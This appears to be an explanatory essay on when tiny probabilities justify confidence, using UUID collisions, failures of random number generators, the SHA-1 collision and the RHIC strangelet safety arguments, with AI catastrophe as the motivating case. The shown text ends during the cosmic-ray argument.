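# The argument from vanishingly small probability: when tiny chances justify confidence and when they mislead

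## The argument and the terms it needs

The argument from vanishingly small probability holds that if an event is extremely unlikely, people can confidently ignore it. Programmers reason like this every working day, mostly without noticing. Some writers reason similarly about catastrophes that have never happened, including AI catastrophe. Others reverse the argument and conclude that catastrophe is almost certain.

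The programmer's case is the simplest. Software that stores orders, photographs or log entries needs a unique label for every record. Many systems use random identifiers so that machines don't have to get sequential numbers from a central server. The kind that matters here is the version 4 UUID (universally unique identifier), a string of 128 bits, each a 0 or a 1. Six of the bits have fixed values, and a random number generator supplies the other 122. Two machines can label records without ever communicating, and nobody checks afterwards for duplicates.

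When two records receive the same identifier, programmers call it a collision. Raymond Chen's *When you start talking about numbers as small as 2⁻¹²²* (Microsoft, 2016) puts the chance that two version 4 identifiers collide at one in 2¹²², a number with 37 digits. A system that holds billions of identifiers has a higher chance of a collision somewhere because it contains a great many pairs. *Universally Unique IDentifiers (UUIDs)* (Davis, Peabody and Leach, 2024), the current internet standard for these identifiers, states that nobody can guarantee global uniqueness unless the machines share what they know, but that this sharing is unnecessary for practical purposes.

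### The premises and their mirror image

In numbered steps the argument goes as follows:

1. Engineers treat a sufficiently improbable event as one that will not happen.
2. They are right to do so.
3. The feared catastrophe is comparably improbable.
4. So people may dismiss it.

Premise 1 is a fair description of practice. In LibreTexts' *What Qualifies as "Negligible" Success Probability?*, a chapter of a cryptography textbook, Mike Rosulek writes that an attack with a success probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ "should not really count as an attack", while one that succeeds half the time should. He says cryptographers have to draw a line somewhere in between, and it is not clear exactly where.

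Cryptographers call a function *f*(*n*) negligible if *p*(*n*) × *f*(*n*) goes to zero as *n* grows, for every polynomial *p*. For example, a blind guess at a secret key of *n* bits succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is negligible. An attacker who makes *n*⁴² guesses raises the chance to *n*⁴²/2ⁿ, but that still shrinks towards zero as keys get longer. Because the definition describes how fast a chance falls as the key gets longer, it can't be used to decide whether a fixed chance, such as one in a trillion, is small enough.

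Premise 3 extends the argument beyond engineering. The comparison with identifiers is best read as a form of argument rather than any one person's thesis. Brian Chau defends a related argument in From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*. He holds that very low probabilities of AI catastrophe can be reasonable, but he argues from the behaviour of large systems and never mentions identifiers.

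The mirror version keeps the first two premises, but its third premise is that a *good* outcome is comparably improbable, and its conclusion is that disaster is certain. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, describes a starting point that lends itself to this version. Debates about AI and existential risk usually assume that humanity goes on surviving and then ask how likely a catastrophe is. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, on whose work she comments, instead assume that powerful AI systems will destroy humanity and then ask how humanity might be saved. Starting there does not commit anyone to near-certain doom, but it does mean that survival, rather than catastrophe, is the outcome that has to be argued for.

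In the mirror version, a one-in-a-million chance of a good outcome leaves 999,999 chances in a million for outcomes that are not good. Disaster accounts for all 999,999 only if every possible outcome is either good or a disaster. Anyone who thinks a mediocre future is possible has to give it some of that probability.

### Two ways to dismiss an event

"Dismiss" in step 4 can mean either not believing that the event will happen or not acting on the possibility that it will. The two usually go together with random identifiers, so they are easy to confuse.

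A chance can be small enough to justify confidence that something will not happen, yet large enough to justify preparing for it. Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, puts the failure rate of jet engines at about one per 400,000 flight hours, and the chance of a failure on a typical flight at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. A pilot has good reason to believe that the engines will keep running today, but still plans before take-off for the loss of one, has practised the emergency in a simulator, and flies an aircraft that can reach a nearby airport on the remaining engine. Asteroids are a more extreme case. Lewis puts the rate of "planet killer" collisions at around one in a million to one in ten million per century, and people still search the sky for such asteroids.

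Conversely, a person can believe something without acting on it. Someone who is fairly sure it will drizzle may leave the umbrella at home because getting a little wet is no great hardship.

Belief and action are separate even in the rules for identifiers. Davis and colleagues compare a collision that gives two log entries the same label and makes some statistics wrong with one in which a duplicate key sends an aircraft on the wrong course. Developers of the first system may keep using ordinary identifiers, but developers of the second must build in as much resistance to collisions as they can. If both systems create the same number of labels in the same way, a collision is equally unlikely in each, and a sensible engineer would expect it in neither. The advice still differs because a collision would do much more harm in the second system.

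The word "epsilon" also blurs the line. Mathematicians use the letter for an arbitrarily small quantity, and people sometimes use its name for a tiny chance. One contributor to the discussion of *Epsilon is not a probability, it's a cop-out* uses it for the chance that the chair they are sitting on is an illusion, and explains it as a chance too low to be worth the time it would take to work out. This is a decision about effort, so it concerns how to act. If the chair stood at the edge of a cliff, working out the chance would be worth the time.

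An argument may therefore move without justification from its third premise, that nobody should *expect* the catastrophe, to the conclusion that nobody should *prepare* for it. The mirror version has the same gap, because a person can think survival unlikely and still work for it, as a doctor does with a patient whose chances are poor.

### What the numbers mean

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, and people use such numbers to express at least two different things. One is long-run frequency, the share of trials in which something happens if the trials go on for long enough. For example, a fair die shows a six in about one throw out of six. The other is degree of belief. A juror who thinks it 90% likely that a witness is honest is expressing how sure they are, without having counted anything. SIUE's *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability* summarises the subjectivist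 view, on which the believer is a rational agent whose degrees of belief satisfy the axioms of probability. On this view, the juror must give exactly 10% to the witness not being honest.

The identifier figure follows from the generator's construction, which uses 122 bits, each with two equally likely values. It looks like a frequency, but nobody obtained it by counting 2¹²² cases. Karl Popper's account, in which a probability is a physical disposition to produce outcomes of a certain kind, may fit it better. But one can still check the reasoning by counting on a smaller scale. With 20-bit labels, the chance of a match is about one in a million, and a computer can generate many millions of pairs and count the matches.

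Nobody can do this with a catastrophe that would happen once or never. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, Alan Hájek suggests that philosophers might do better to treat the interpretations as analyses of various concepts of probability, and the difference between those concepts seems to start to matter with such catastrophes. According to *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, the chance that a bridge fails and the chance that AI kills everyone can both be written as numbers without being the same type of probability. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, draws a related line between risk and uncertainty in estimates of AI catastrophe. In the usual sense of those words, a gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces risk because the chances are known, while someone who cannot even list the possible outcomes faces uncertainty.

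A probability must also be the probability of a specified event. Sven Ove Hansson points out in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that knowing the chance of failure in an electrical system does not mean knowing everything that can go wrong with it. Fires and electrical accidents have their own probabilities. The period matters too, since an engine is less likely to fail in one hour than over a whole flight. "The feared catastrophe" in premise 3 therefore needs a description and a time span before anyone can call it comparable to something else.

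**Conditional probability** is the chance of one thing given another. The chance of drawing a king from a full pack of cards is 4 in 52, or 1 in 13. If a friend looks at the card and says it is a face card, the chance rises to 1 in 3, because four of the twelve face cards are kings. In symbols, P(king | face card) = 1/3, where the bar means "given". In general, P(X | A) is the probability that X and A both hold, divided by the probability of A. The order matters, because P(face card | king) is 1. Chen's figure is also conditional. It is the chance that two identifiers match *given* that the generator supplies 122 unpredictable bits.

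**Odds** compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so a probability of 1 in 5 means odds of 1 to 4. (Engineers often say "odds of one in a million" when they mean a probability, but at that size the difference is too small to matter.) Odds are most useful near certainty. The probabilities 99% and 99.9999% look close, but as odds they are 99 to 1 and 999,999 to 1, which differ by a factor of about ten thousand. Going from 1% down to 0.0001% changes the odds by the same factor, so being 99.9999% sure of doom is as strong a claim as being 99.9999% sure of safety.

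**Powers of ten** keep the zeros manageable. One in a thousand is 10⁻³ and one in a million is 10⁻⁶; each step down in the exponent makes the event ten times less likely. Computer scientists prefer powers of two, and since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten steps in their notation are worth about three in the other. LibreTexts has a table that gives some feel for the scale, in round figures:

| Probability | About as likely as |
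|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | a full house in five-card poker |
| 2⁻²⁰ | a royal flush |
| 2⁻²⁸ | winning this week's Powerball jackpot |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | a royal flush in two consecutive games |

The identifier figure, 2⁻¹²², is about 2 × 10⁻³⁷, so "comparably improbable" sets a very strict standard. A catastrophe with a probability of one in a million is very unlikely by everyday standards, but it is still about thirty powers of ten more likely than a match between two given identifiers. Someone who wants to justify the same confidence as the programmer can either defend a probability close to 2⁻¹²² or explain why a much larger one is small enough.

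**Expected loss** is the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity. A 1% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $10. In his entry on risk for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson lists this product as one of several meanings of "risk", alongside the unwanted event itself, its cause and its probability. Expected loss explains the advice about log entries and aircraft. Suppose each system has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision over its lifetime. If a duplicate log entry costs $10 to fix, the expected loss is a thousandth of a cent. If a crash costs $1 billion, leaving aside the deaths for now, the expected loss is $1,000.

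Some philosophers do not accept that account of risk, although multiplication remains the standard tool. *Three conceptions of risk* compares it with two rivals that do not use probability. The first measures risk by how close the event is to happening, meaning how little in the world would have to be different. A lottery win is close in this sense because only a few balls would need to fall differently. The second measures risk by how far the event would depart from the normal course of things. The paper argues that both are unacceptable in any theory of how people ought to decide because they handle uncertainty and change badly.

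### Where each premise is open to question

Premises 1 and 2 raise the engineering question of what programmers know that justifies their confidence in random identifiers, and when they should lose that confidence.

Premise 3 takes more work because it requires explaining where the tiny probability of catastrophe came from. A calculation gives the chance of an event on the assumption that the calculation is sound, so we also need to ask how likely it is to contain a mistake. If the number comes from multiplying many fractions together, we need to check whether multiplying them was legitimate. Other tiny numbers rest on the fact that nothing similar has ever happened, or on the judgement of people with a track record of forecasting, and we then need to ask how much such a record can support.

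The move from premise 3 to step 4 depends on how small a chance has to be before people may stop acting on it, and on whether that threshold changes when the possible loss is enormous. Arguments about the burden of proof bear on both premise 3 and step 4, because the evidence people need to believe a claim may differ from the evidence they need to allow an action. Predictions about AI are a test case for every step of both versions of the argument, since some people are nearly certain of safety, others are nearly certain of doom, and nobody can run the experiment in advance.

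## Why engineers can rely on random identifiers

The probability that random identifiers will collide is tiny and takes only a short calculation to find. Programmers are right to ignore collisions, but only because they know a good deal about where that probability comes from.

### The birthday calculation

A version 4 identifier has 122 random bits, so it can take about 5.3 × 10³⁶ values. If *N* is the number of possible values, two given identifiers match with probability 1/*N*.

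Each of a system's *n* identifiers can pair with *n* − 1 others. That counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, each with a 1/*N* chance of matching. Adding up those chances gives *n*(*n* − 1)/(2*N*), or roughly *n*²/(2*N*). This slightly overestimates the chance of a collision, because it counts a system with two collisions twice, but the difference doesn't matter when the result is tiny.

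For larger chances, it is easier to start from the probability of no collision. The second identifier differs from the first with probability 1 − 1/*N*, the third differs from both with probability 1 − 2/*N*, and so on. The product of these probabilities is approximately e^(−*n*²/2*N*), where e is about 2.718. This equals one half when *n*² is 2*N* × 0.693, which makes *n* about 1.18 times the square root of *N*. The square root of 2¹²² is 2⁶¹, so the chance of a collision reaches one half at about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ identifiers.

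Statisticians know this as the birthday problem. With 365 possible birthdays, the same formula gives 22.5, and a group of 23 is slightly more likely than not to include two people who share a birthday. Most people guess a much higher number because they think of matches with their own birthday and forget the other pairs.

| Identifiers in the system | Chance of at least one collision |
|---|---|
| 15,000 | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ |
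| 1 million | 9 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| 1 billion | 9 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1 trillion | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 103 trillion | one in a billion |
| 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | one in two |

A company that made a billion identifiers every second would need about 86 years to reach the number in the last row, and about 43 million terabytes to store them. But the chance of a collision grows with the square of the number of identifiers, so a system with a thousand times as many records is a million times as likely to have one.

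### What the generator has to provide

The figure of 2¹²² is correct only if every value is equally likely and the draws are independent. Computers follow instructions, so they have to get unpredictability from physical sources, such as electrical noise or the exact timing of hardware signals. The operating system collects this as a seed, and a pseudorandom number generator expands the seed into a long stream of bits. The generator is cryptographically secure if somebody who sees part of the stream cannot feasibly work out the rest.

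*RFC 9562*, an internet standard by Davis and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, permits either truly random or pseudorandom numbers in version 4 identifiers. Programmers should use a cryptographically secure generator unless the environment has no suitable one. They also have to make sure the generator gets a new seed when its state changes, for example when a running program splits into two copies. Otherwise, both copies could continue the same sequence of numbers and produce the same identifiers. Anyone who creates identifiers on many machines must be willing to rely on each machine's random source.

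The standard recommends a secure generator but does not require one. It uses "should", which in internet standards allows programmers to do otherwise for a good reason, rather than "must", which allows no exceptions. A program can therefore comply and still fall well short of 122 bits of entropy.

A generator that starts from a 32-bit seed has only 2³² possible starting points, about 4.3 billion, so its first identifier has at most that many possible values, even though it is 128 bits long and looks as random as any other. *Bug 19836*, a report about the standard library of the programming language D, describes this fault. Among 77,000 independent programs, there was a 50% chance that at least two would generate the same first identifier, and all their later identifiers would then match as well. The figure of 77,000 comes from the birthday formula, with 2³² in place of 2¹²². The proposed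 fix was to seed the generator with 64 bits of entropy on 64-bit machines, which raises the number of programs needed for a 50% chance of a match to about five billion.

### Where the trust comes from

Perhaps the most important reason to trust the calculated chance that two identifiers match is that engineers built the randomness in. Unlike someone estimating the chance of a flood, they can also make the chance smaller, since each extra random bit halves it.

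Engineers can also test the source by drawing millions of bits and checking that about half are 1s, that every eight-bit pattern appears about equally often, and that long blocks do not repeat. These tests quickly catch a generator with a stuck bit. They would probably miss the fault in D, because each program's stream looks fine by itself and the problem appears only when someone compares streams from many programs. Engineers therefore also have to read the code and trace where the seed comes from.

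Experience at scale also supports the number, but only indirectly. Suppose a company has made a trillion identifiers, and its databases would have rejected any duplicate. If its generator had only 77 bits of entropy, the company would have had about a 96% chance of seeing a duplicate by now. A clean record is therefore good evidence that the generator has more than 77 bits. It is almost no evidence about the other 45 of the 122, for which the company depends on the generator's design. No realistic amount of experience could establish a probability of 2⁻¹²² on its own.

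Finally, programmers can usually detect a collision and repair it. A database can reject any record whose identifier is already in use, and the program can then generate a new identifier and try again, all within a fraction of a second. But this works only where the records end up in one place, and the IETF recommends against a central registry, which could become a bottleneck as the system grows. In a system that never checks, a duplicate might overwrite an invoice or mix up two customers, and the error could go unnoticed for months.

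All of this gives engineers reasons to think the assumptions behind the 2⁻¹²² calculation hold, and some protection if they don't, but it doesn't make the number itself more accurate.

### Chen's estimate and other supposed zeros

Some programmers distrust version 4 identifiers because a collision is possible, however unlikely. They prefer version 1, an older kind that combines the time with the machine's address, so that two correctly made identifiers can never match. Raymond Chen of Microsoft objected in 2016 that this guarantee holds only if nothing goes wrong while the machine is making the identifier, and he calculated the probability of one such failure.

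Chen calculated the chance that a memory error corrupts an identifier in the nanosecond between its creation and the moment the program copies it somewhere safe. He started from research that put memory errors at 25,000 to 70,000 per billion hours for each megabit, or about one error for every 2³⁵ hours that a single bit spends in memory. An identifier has 2⁷ bits and an hour has about 2⁴² nanoseconds, so the chance is 2⁷/(2³⁵ × 2⁴²), or 2⁻⁷⁰.

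This probability is tiny, but it is still 2⁵² (about 4.5 quadrillion) times the chance that two given identifiers match.

Chen was disputing the idea that version 1 identifiers have zero chance of colliding. He added a note to clarify that he was not saying memory errors cause more collisions than chance does. A flipped bit in a version 4 identifier produces another arbitrary value, which is very unlikely to match an existing identifier. His comparison also covers only one identifier and one pair. The gap narrows in a larger system, because the number of possible corruptions grows with the number of identifiers, while the number of pairs grows with its square. With a billion identifiers, corruption during that nanosecond is still about nine million times as likely as a collision.

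Chen also mentions processor failures, disk errors and programming mistakes, the last of which must be far more common than one in 2⁷⁰. A programmer who says "the chance of a duplicate is 2⁻¹²²" is counting only the chance that two properly generated identifiers match. The chance of a duplicate from any cause depends almost entirely on the failures that the calculation ignores. The same is true of any calculation that might contain a mistake, and the next section discusses a general formula for it. Engineers can accept this because they can repair most of the damage and because the ignored failures are also rare, though much more likely than 2⁻¹²².

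### The duplicate of May 2026

In May 2026 a programmer with the username mittermayr posted *We just had an actual UUID v4 collision* on the discussion site Hacker News. The programmer's software, a kind of cash register, labelled each invoice with an identifier. Its database, which held only about 15,000 records and had a rule against repeats, flagged a new invoice with the same identifier as one from 2025. The programmer suspected that the software had inserted one invoice twice, but checked and concluded that it had not.

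A set of 15,000 records contains about 112 million pairs. Dividing that by the 5.3 × 10³⁶ possible identifiers gives a chance of about 2 × 10⁻²⁹, or one in 47 octillion, that any two records match.

Bayes' rule shows why luck is such a poor explanation. To compare two explanations of the same event, take the probability of each explanation before the event, and multiply it by the probability that the event would happen if that explanation were true. The ratio of the two products gives the odds between the explanations. In this case:

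odds of fault to chance = [P(fault) × P(duplicate | fault)] ÷ [P(no fault) × P(duplicate | no fault)]

The chance of no fault is close to 1, so the second product is about 2 × 10⁻²⁹. For the first, suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a database of this kind both has a faulty source and gets a duplicate from that fault. This figure is only an illustration, as nobody has measured it. The odds are then 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻²⁹, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ to 1 in favour of a fault. The probability that the duplicate came from luck alone is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

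One in a billion is, if anything, too low. If every identifier in the database had come from a fresh 32-bit seed, as in the fault in D, the chance of a duplicate among 15,000 records would be about 2.6%. The first product would then equal one in a billion if only one database in 26 million had such a fault. The conclusion barely depends on the exact figure, because luck would be as likely an explanation as a fault only if that figure were as low as 2 × 10⁻²⁹.

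Having many databases in the world barely changes the odds between luck and a fault as the explanation for a collision. One reader objected, roughly, that there are a great many databases and people post about the one where something odd happened. But if there were a billion databases of this size, the chance that any of them would have a collision by luck would still be only about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, and faults would also have a billion opportunities.

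Bayes' rule helps much less in deciding which fault occurred. The account is the user's own, and nobody else seems to have examined the database. The programmer may have misread the logs, the software may have resent an old identifier, or somebody may have made the story up. Each of these seems more likely than one in a billion, so the calculation rules out luck but doesn't establish that the random source was bad.

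The most useful clue is that the two identifiers came from different places. According to mittermayr, a user's phone made the first, when the app still created identifiers on the device, and an Ubuntu server made the second. A poor random number generator on the phone was an obvious possible cause. The identifier library, by uuidjs, relies on its platform's random functions. React Native, a toolkit for building phone apps, lacks one of these functions, so developers have to add a substitute, and readers pointed out that some substitutes are weak.

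As another reader noticed, a faulty generator on the phone can't explain the match by itself. If the server's generator worked properly, its new identifier had a 1 in 2¹²² chance of matching the phone's, even if the phone always produced the same value. So either the server's generator was faulty too, or the server never made a new identifier. The second could have happened if an old copy of the app was still sending its own identifiers, though that is a guess.

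Another reader thought a recent change to the library was the cause. An internal function now returned the same block of memory on every call, so a second call overwrote the result of the first. After looking further, the reader concluded that identifiers were probably safe, because the rest of the library does not use the block in a way that would let this happen. Nobody in the discussion established a cause, and no later explanation seems to have appeared.

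### When the randomness fails

One reader on a forum, who described work on high-reliability systems, called such duplicates "surprisingly common". According to this reader, hardware defects and ordinary bugs can ruin a source of entropy, and some developers do not understand what a good source requires. Checking a source continuously takes a lot of resources, so hardly anybody does it, and people discover the problem when a collision occurs. This is one person's opinion, but documented failures support it.

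Googlebot, the program that reads web pages for Google's search engine, runs the scripts on those pages. Its random number generator is deterministic, so it can produce the same "random" sequence on another visit. Readers of the post by mittermayr quoted a warning from the library's documentation that identifiers made in Googlebot may repeat. The warning advised developers to check for duplicates or to stop Googlebot from writing to their databases. Such a generator isn't broken and may suit a search engine well, but the birthday calculation doesn't apply to it.

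The best-known failure is probably the one in Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system. In 2006 a maintainer removed some lines from Debian's copy of OpenSSL, a library that makes encryption keys, because a checking tool had flagged them. Those lines fed unpredictable data into the random number generator. Without them, the only input that varied between runs was the number the operating system assigns to each running program, which had at most 32,768 possible values. The library could therefore produce only about 32,768 different keys for each combination of machine type, key type and key length, and anyone could generate them all and try each in turn. People made weak keys for well over a year before Debian announced the flaw in May 2008.

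Putting the failures beside the intended design shows how much they change the birthday calculation:

| Values the source can really produce | Draws needed for an even chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁵ (Debian's keys, 2006 to 2008) | about 213 |
| 2³² (D's identifiers before the repair) | about 77,000 |
| 2⁶⁴ (D's identifiers with a 64-bit seed) | about 5 billion |
| 2¹²² (a sound version 4 generator) | about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ |

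Nadia Heninger and colleagues looked for failures of this kind across the internet. In *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012), they collected and compared the public keys of millions of machines. They found that 0.75% of the certificates used for secure connections shared keys because the machines had too little entropy when generating them. An RSA public key, the most common kind at the time, contains the product of two large secret prime numbers. When two machines had different keys that shared one prime, the researchers could find it with a simple calculation on the public keys and then work out both private keys. In this way they obtained the private keys of 0.5% of the machines that offered secure web connections.

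Many of the devices at fault were routers and similar hardware that generated their keys when first switched on, before they had gathered much unpredictable data. Thousands of devices of one model ran the same software from nearly the same starting state, so they produced the same values. The birthday calculation assumes that each machine's draw is independent of the others, but an identical fault in identical devices makes their draws match far more often than they would by chance.

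Processors can also be at fault. Many modern chips have an instruction called RDSEED that supplies random bits from hardware. In 2025 AMD disclosed that the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of this instruction were faulty on its "Zen 5" processors, while the 64-bit form was sound. NIST's *CVE-2025-62626* (2025) records the fault in the American government's database of security flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-68313* (2025), which covers the corresponding repair to Linux, reports that the instruction returned 0 far too often and signalled success each time.

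The false signal was the dangerous part, because a program that knows a source has failed can wait or use another one. Until a permanent repair was ready, AMD suggested using the 64-bit form, hiding the instruction from software, or treating every 0 as a failure and trying again. Trying again adds very little work, since a sound 32-bit source returns 0 only about once in four billion calls. Operating systems usually mix several sources, so the fault may not have caused any duplicate identifiers, but it affected a component that programmers have good reason to trust.

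Engineers have responded partly by relying less on randomness. Version 7 identifiers, which the IETF also defines, begin with the time in milliseconds and fill most of the remaining space with up to 74 random bits. Two of them can match only if they contain the same millisecond. A repeat after a year, like the one mittermayr described, could not happen if the clocks were right. Chen made the same point about version 1's dependence on correct clocks. A device that makes identifiers during start-up, before it has set its clock, may use a time in 1970. The reader who had worked on high-reliability systems said that many of them forbid version 4 and build labels from parts whose uniqueness does not depend on chance.

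### Chance and design

In all of these cases the source of randomness failed by accident. Even when the source works perfectly, the calculation can be irrelevant if somebody is trying to produce a collision.

Git, the system most programmers use to keep the history of their code, has traditionally labelled files with a hash function called SHA-1. A hash function computes a short label from the contents of a file, and SHA-1's labels are 160 bits long. The labels are not random, since the same file always gets the same label, but for ordinary files they behave as if they had been drawn at random, so the birthday calculation works well.

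In a well-known passage, the handbook *Pro Git*, by Scott Chacon and Ben Straub, illustrates how safe this is with an imaginary case in which 6.5 billion people each produce the equivalent of the entire history of the Linux kernel, or 6.5 million files and other objects, every second and put it all into one collection. The book estimates that it would take about two years to reach an even chance of one collision. The formula above gives about thirteen months, but the difference hardly affects the conclusion. According to the book, an accidental collision is less likely than every member of a programming team being killed by wolves in unrelated incidents on the same night.

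The word "unrelated" matters there, since a team on a camping trip might well meet one pack of wolves together. The word "accidental" (the book says "organic") matters too, because matching labels can also be made deliberately. In February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files that they had made to have the same SHA-1 label.

The researchers relied on known weaknesses in SHA-1, not luck. Cryptographers had known since 2005 that the function's internal steps were flawed. If two files differ in carefully chosen places, the differences can be made to cancel out as the function works through them. This let the researchers search only where a match was unusually likely. They needed about 2⁶³ computations, roughly a hundred thousand times fewer than the 2⁸⁰ or so attempts that the birthday calculation gives for a random search. They estimated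 the work at about 6,500 years for a single processor plus 110 years for a single graphics chip, spread over many machines.

The announcement did not change the chance that two ordinary files would share a label, which was still 1 in 2¹⁶⁰. But that figure had only ever covered accidental matches, not ones that a determined person could create. After somebody added the two PDFs to the code of WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, as part of a test, the project's version control system stopped working properly because it had not been built to handle two files with the same label.

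The search was easier because the researchers could choose both files. An attacker who has to match a *given* file cannot take advantage of all the possible pairs, and a blind search would need around 2¹⁶⁰ attempts. Nobody has published a practical way to find such a match for SHA-1. How much a search improves on chance therefore depends on what the searcher can control and what weaknesses they know about, and neither can be inferred from the number of possible labels.

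If a program accepts identifiers from its users, a malicious user can cause a collision by copying an existing identifier and submitting it. The probability of a match is then 1, even if the program has a sound generator with 122 bits of entropy, because the attacker doesn't use the generator. The IETF therefore tells programmers not to assume that identifiers are hard to guess, and forbids using them as keys that give access to whoever holds them.

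## The probability an argument states and the probability that it is wrong

A calculation can be right about the chance it describes and still leave out the most likely causes of failure, as the birthday calculation leaves out faulty random sources. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008; published in a journal in 2010) gives a general formula for this problem, written with catastrophes of very low calculated probability in mind.

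### The formula

Let X be the event that the catastrophe happens, and let A be the claim that the argument about it is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

An argument is either sound or unsound, so the formula weights the chance of catastrophe in each case by how likely that case is. A scientific report gives the stated probability, P(X | A), but anyone deciding what to do needs the overall probability, P(X). The second product, the error term, is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is.

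Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks the catastrophe very unlikely even if there is a flaw, and gives that one in a thousand too. The overall probability is then:

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the report had been flawed.

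Nearly all of the total comes from the error term, so a smaller number in the report would barely lower it. If the stated probability were one in 10²⁰ instead of one in a billion, or even zero, the reader's overall probability would still be about one in a million. The reader can lower it much further only by finding reasons to trust the argument more, or to think that a flaw would not matter.

With larger probabilities the correction is too small to notice. If the report had said 10%, the same two guesses would give 9.99%.

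### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts that can fail. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity. The astronomer then builds a model, choosing which bodies to include and giving each a position, speed and mass. Finally, the astronomer does the calculation. The theory doesn't have to be exactly true, only adequate for the job. Newton's laws are adequate for most asteroids but not for electrons in an atom.

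If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculation is correct, then:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

The calculation has its own term because it can be correct even when the model behind it is wrong. If the three terms are 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, for example, the whole argument has a 98.8% chance of being sound.

Science and engineering have had failures of each kind. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics well, but their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

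Ord and colleagues cite Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as an example of a failure of theory. Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but he did not know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. The example also shows how hard it can be to separate theory from model. John Perry, an engineer, pointed out in 1895 that Kelvin's answer would be far too low if heat moved more easily deep in the Earth than near the surface, and some geologists now think this contributed more to Kelvin's error than radioactivity did.

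Nobody has good statistics on how often risk assessments are wrong, so the paper borrows figures from other fields:

| What people examined | Share with errors |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals retracted | 0.006% |
| The same, if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones (a model's estimate) | 0.1% to 1% |
| Drug doses in hospitals | 1% to 2% |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% |
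| Spreadsheets in real use | about 88% |

From this evidence, Ord and colleagues suggest that a typical paper has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that about one simple calculation in a thousand is wrong. They expect risk analysts to be better at arithmetic than hospital staff and to have more time for checking, but not to be thousands of times more reliable.

These rates are only a loose guide to physics. The retractions come from biomedicine, and the paper concedes that mistakes may be rarer in the hard sciences. The true error rate is also higher than the retraction rate, because a journal retracts a paper only when somebody notices a serious problem. But most of the faulty statistics in the two journals came from rounding and copying errors, which don't always change a paper's conclusion. The table is therefore fairly convincing evidence that careful people make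 mistakes more often than once in a billion times, but much weaker evidence of how often a mistake reverses a conclusion.

### Strangelets at Brookhaven

The paper's main test case is the particle collider, a machine that drives beams of particles into each other at nearly the speed of light. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would collide the nuclei of gold atoms. A letter to *Scientific American* raised the possibility of black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he mentioned another hypothetical object, the strangelet. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, the press began asking about it.

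Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would be a small lump of strange matter, which would also contain a third kind, the strange quark. A strangelet with a positive charge would gather electrons, as a nucleus does, and do no harm. A negative one would attract nuclei, which are positive, and might absorb them and grow. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes the possible end result as a ball with roughly the mass of the Earth and a radius of about 100 metres.

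In the main safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued that a disaster required four things to be true. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to do damage, the collider would have to be able to make them, and their stable form would have to be negatively charged. The review gives reasons to doubt each condition. For example, searches had found no stable strange matter anywhere in the universe, and theory suggested that RHIC would be less likely to make strangelets than older, lower-energy machines.

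Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson set out a similar chain of conditions in *Nature*. In the passage that *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes, they add a doubt in brackets after each condition. But they thought the word "unlikely", "however many times it is repeated, just isn't enough" when the disaster would be total.

### The argument from cosmic rays

Physicists therefore wanted evidence that did not depend on theories of strange matter. They looked to cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space that have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. If collisions at a certain energy could destroy a planet, natural ones should have done so already.

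Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used this argument in 1983 against a different fear, that empty space might not be in its lowest energy state. A violent enough collision could then start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its way. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ natural collisions comparable to RHIC's had occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ in its lifetime. Jaffe and colleagues divided RHIC's total by the natural one and put the chance that RHIC would start such a bubble below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

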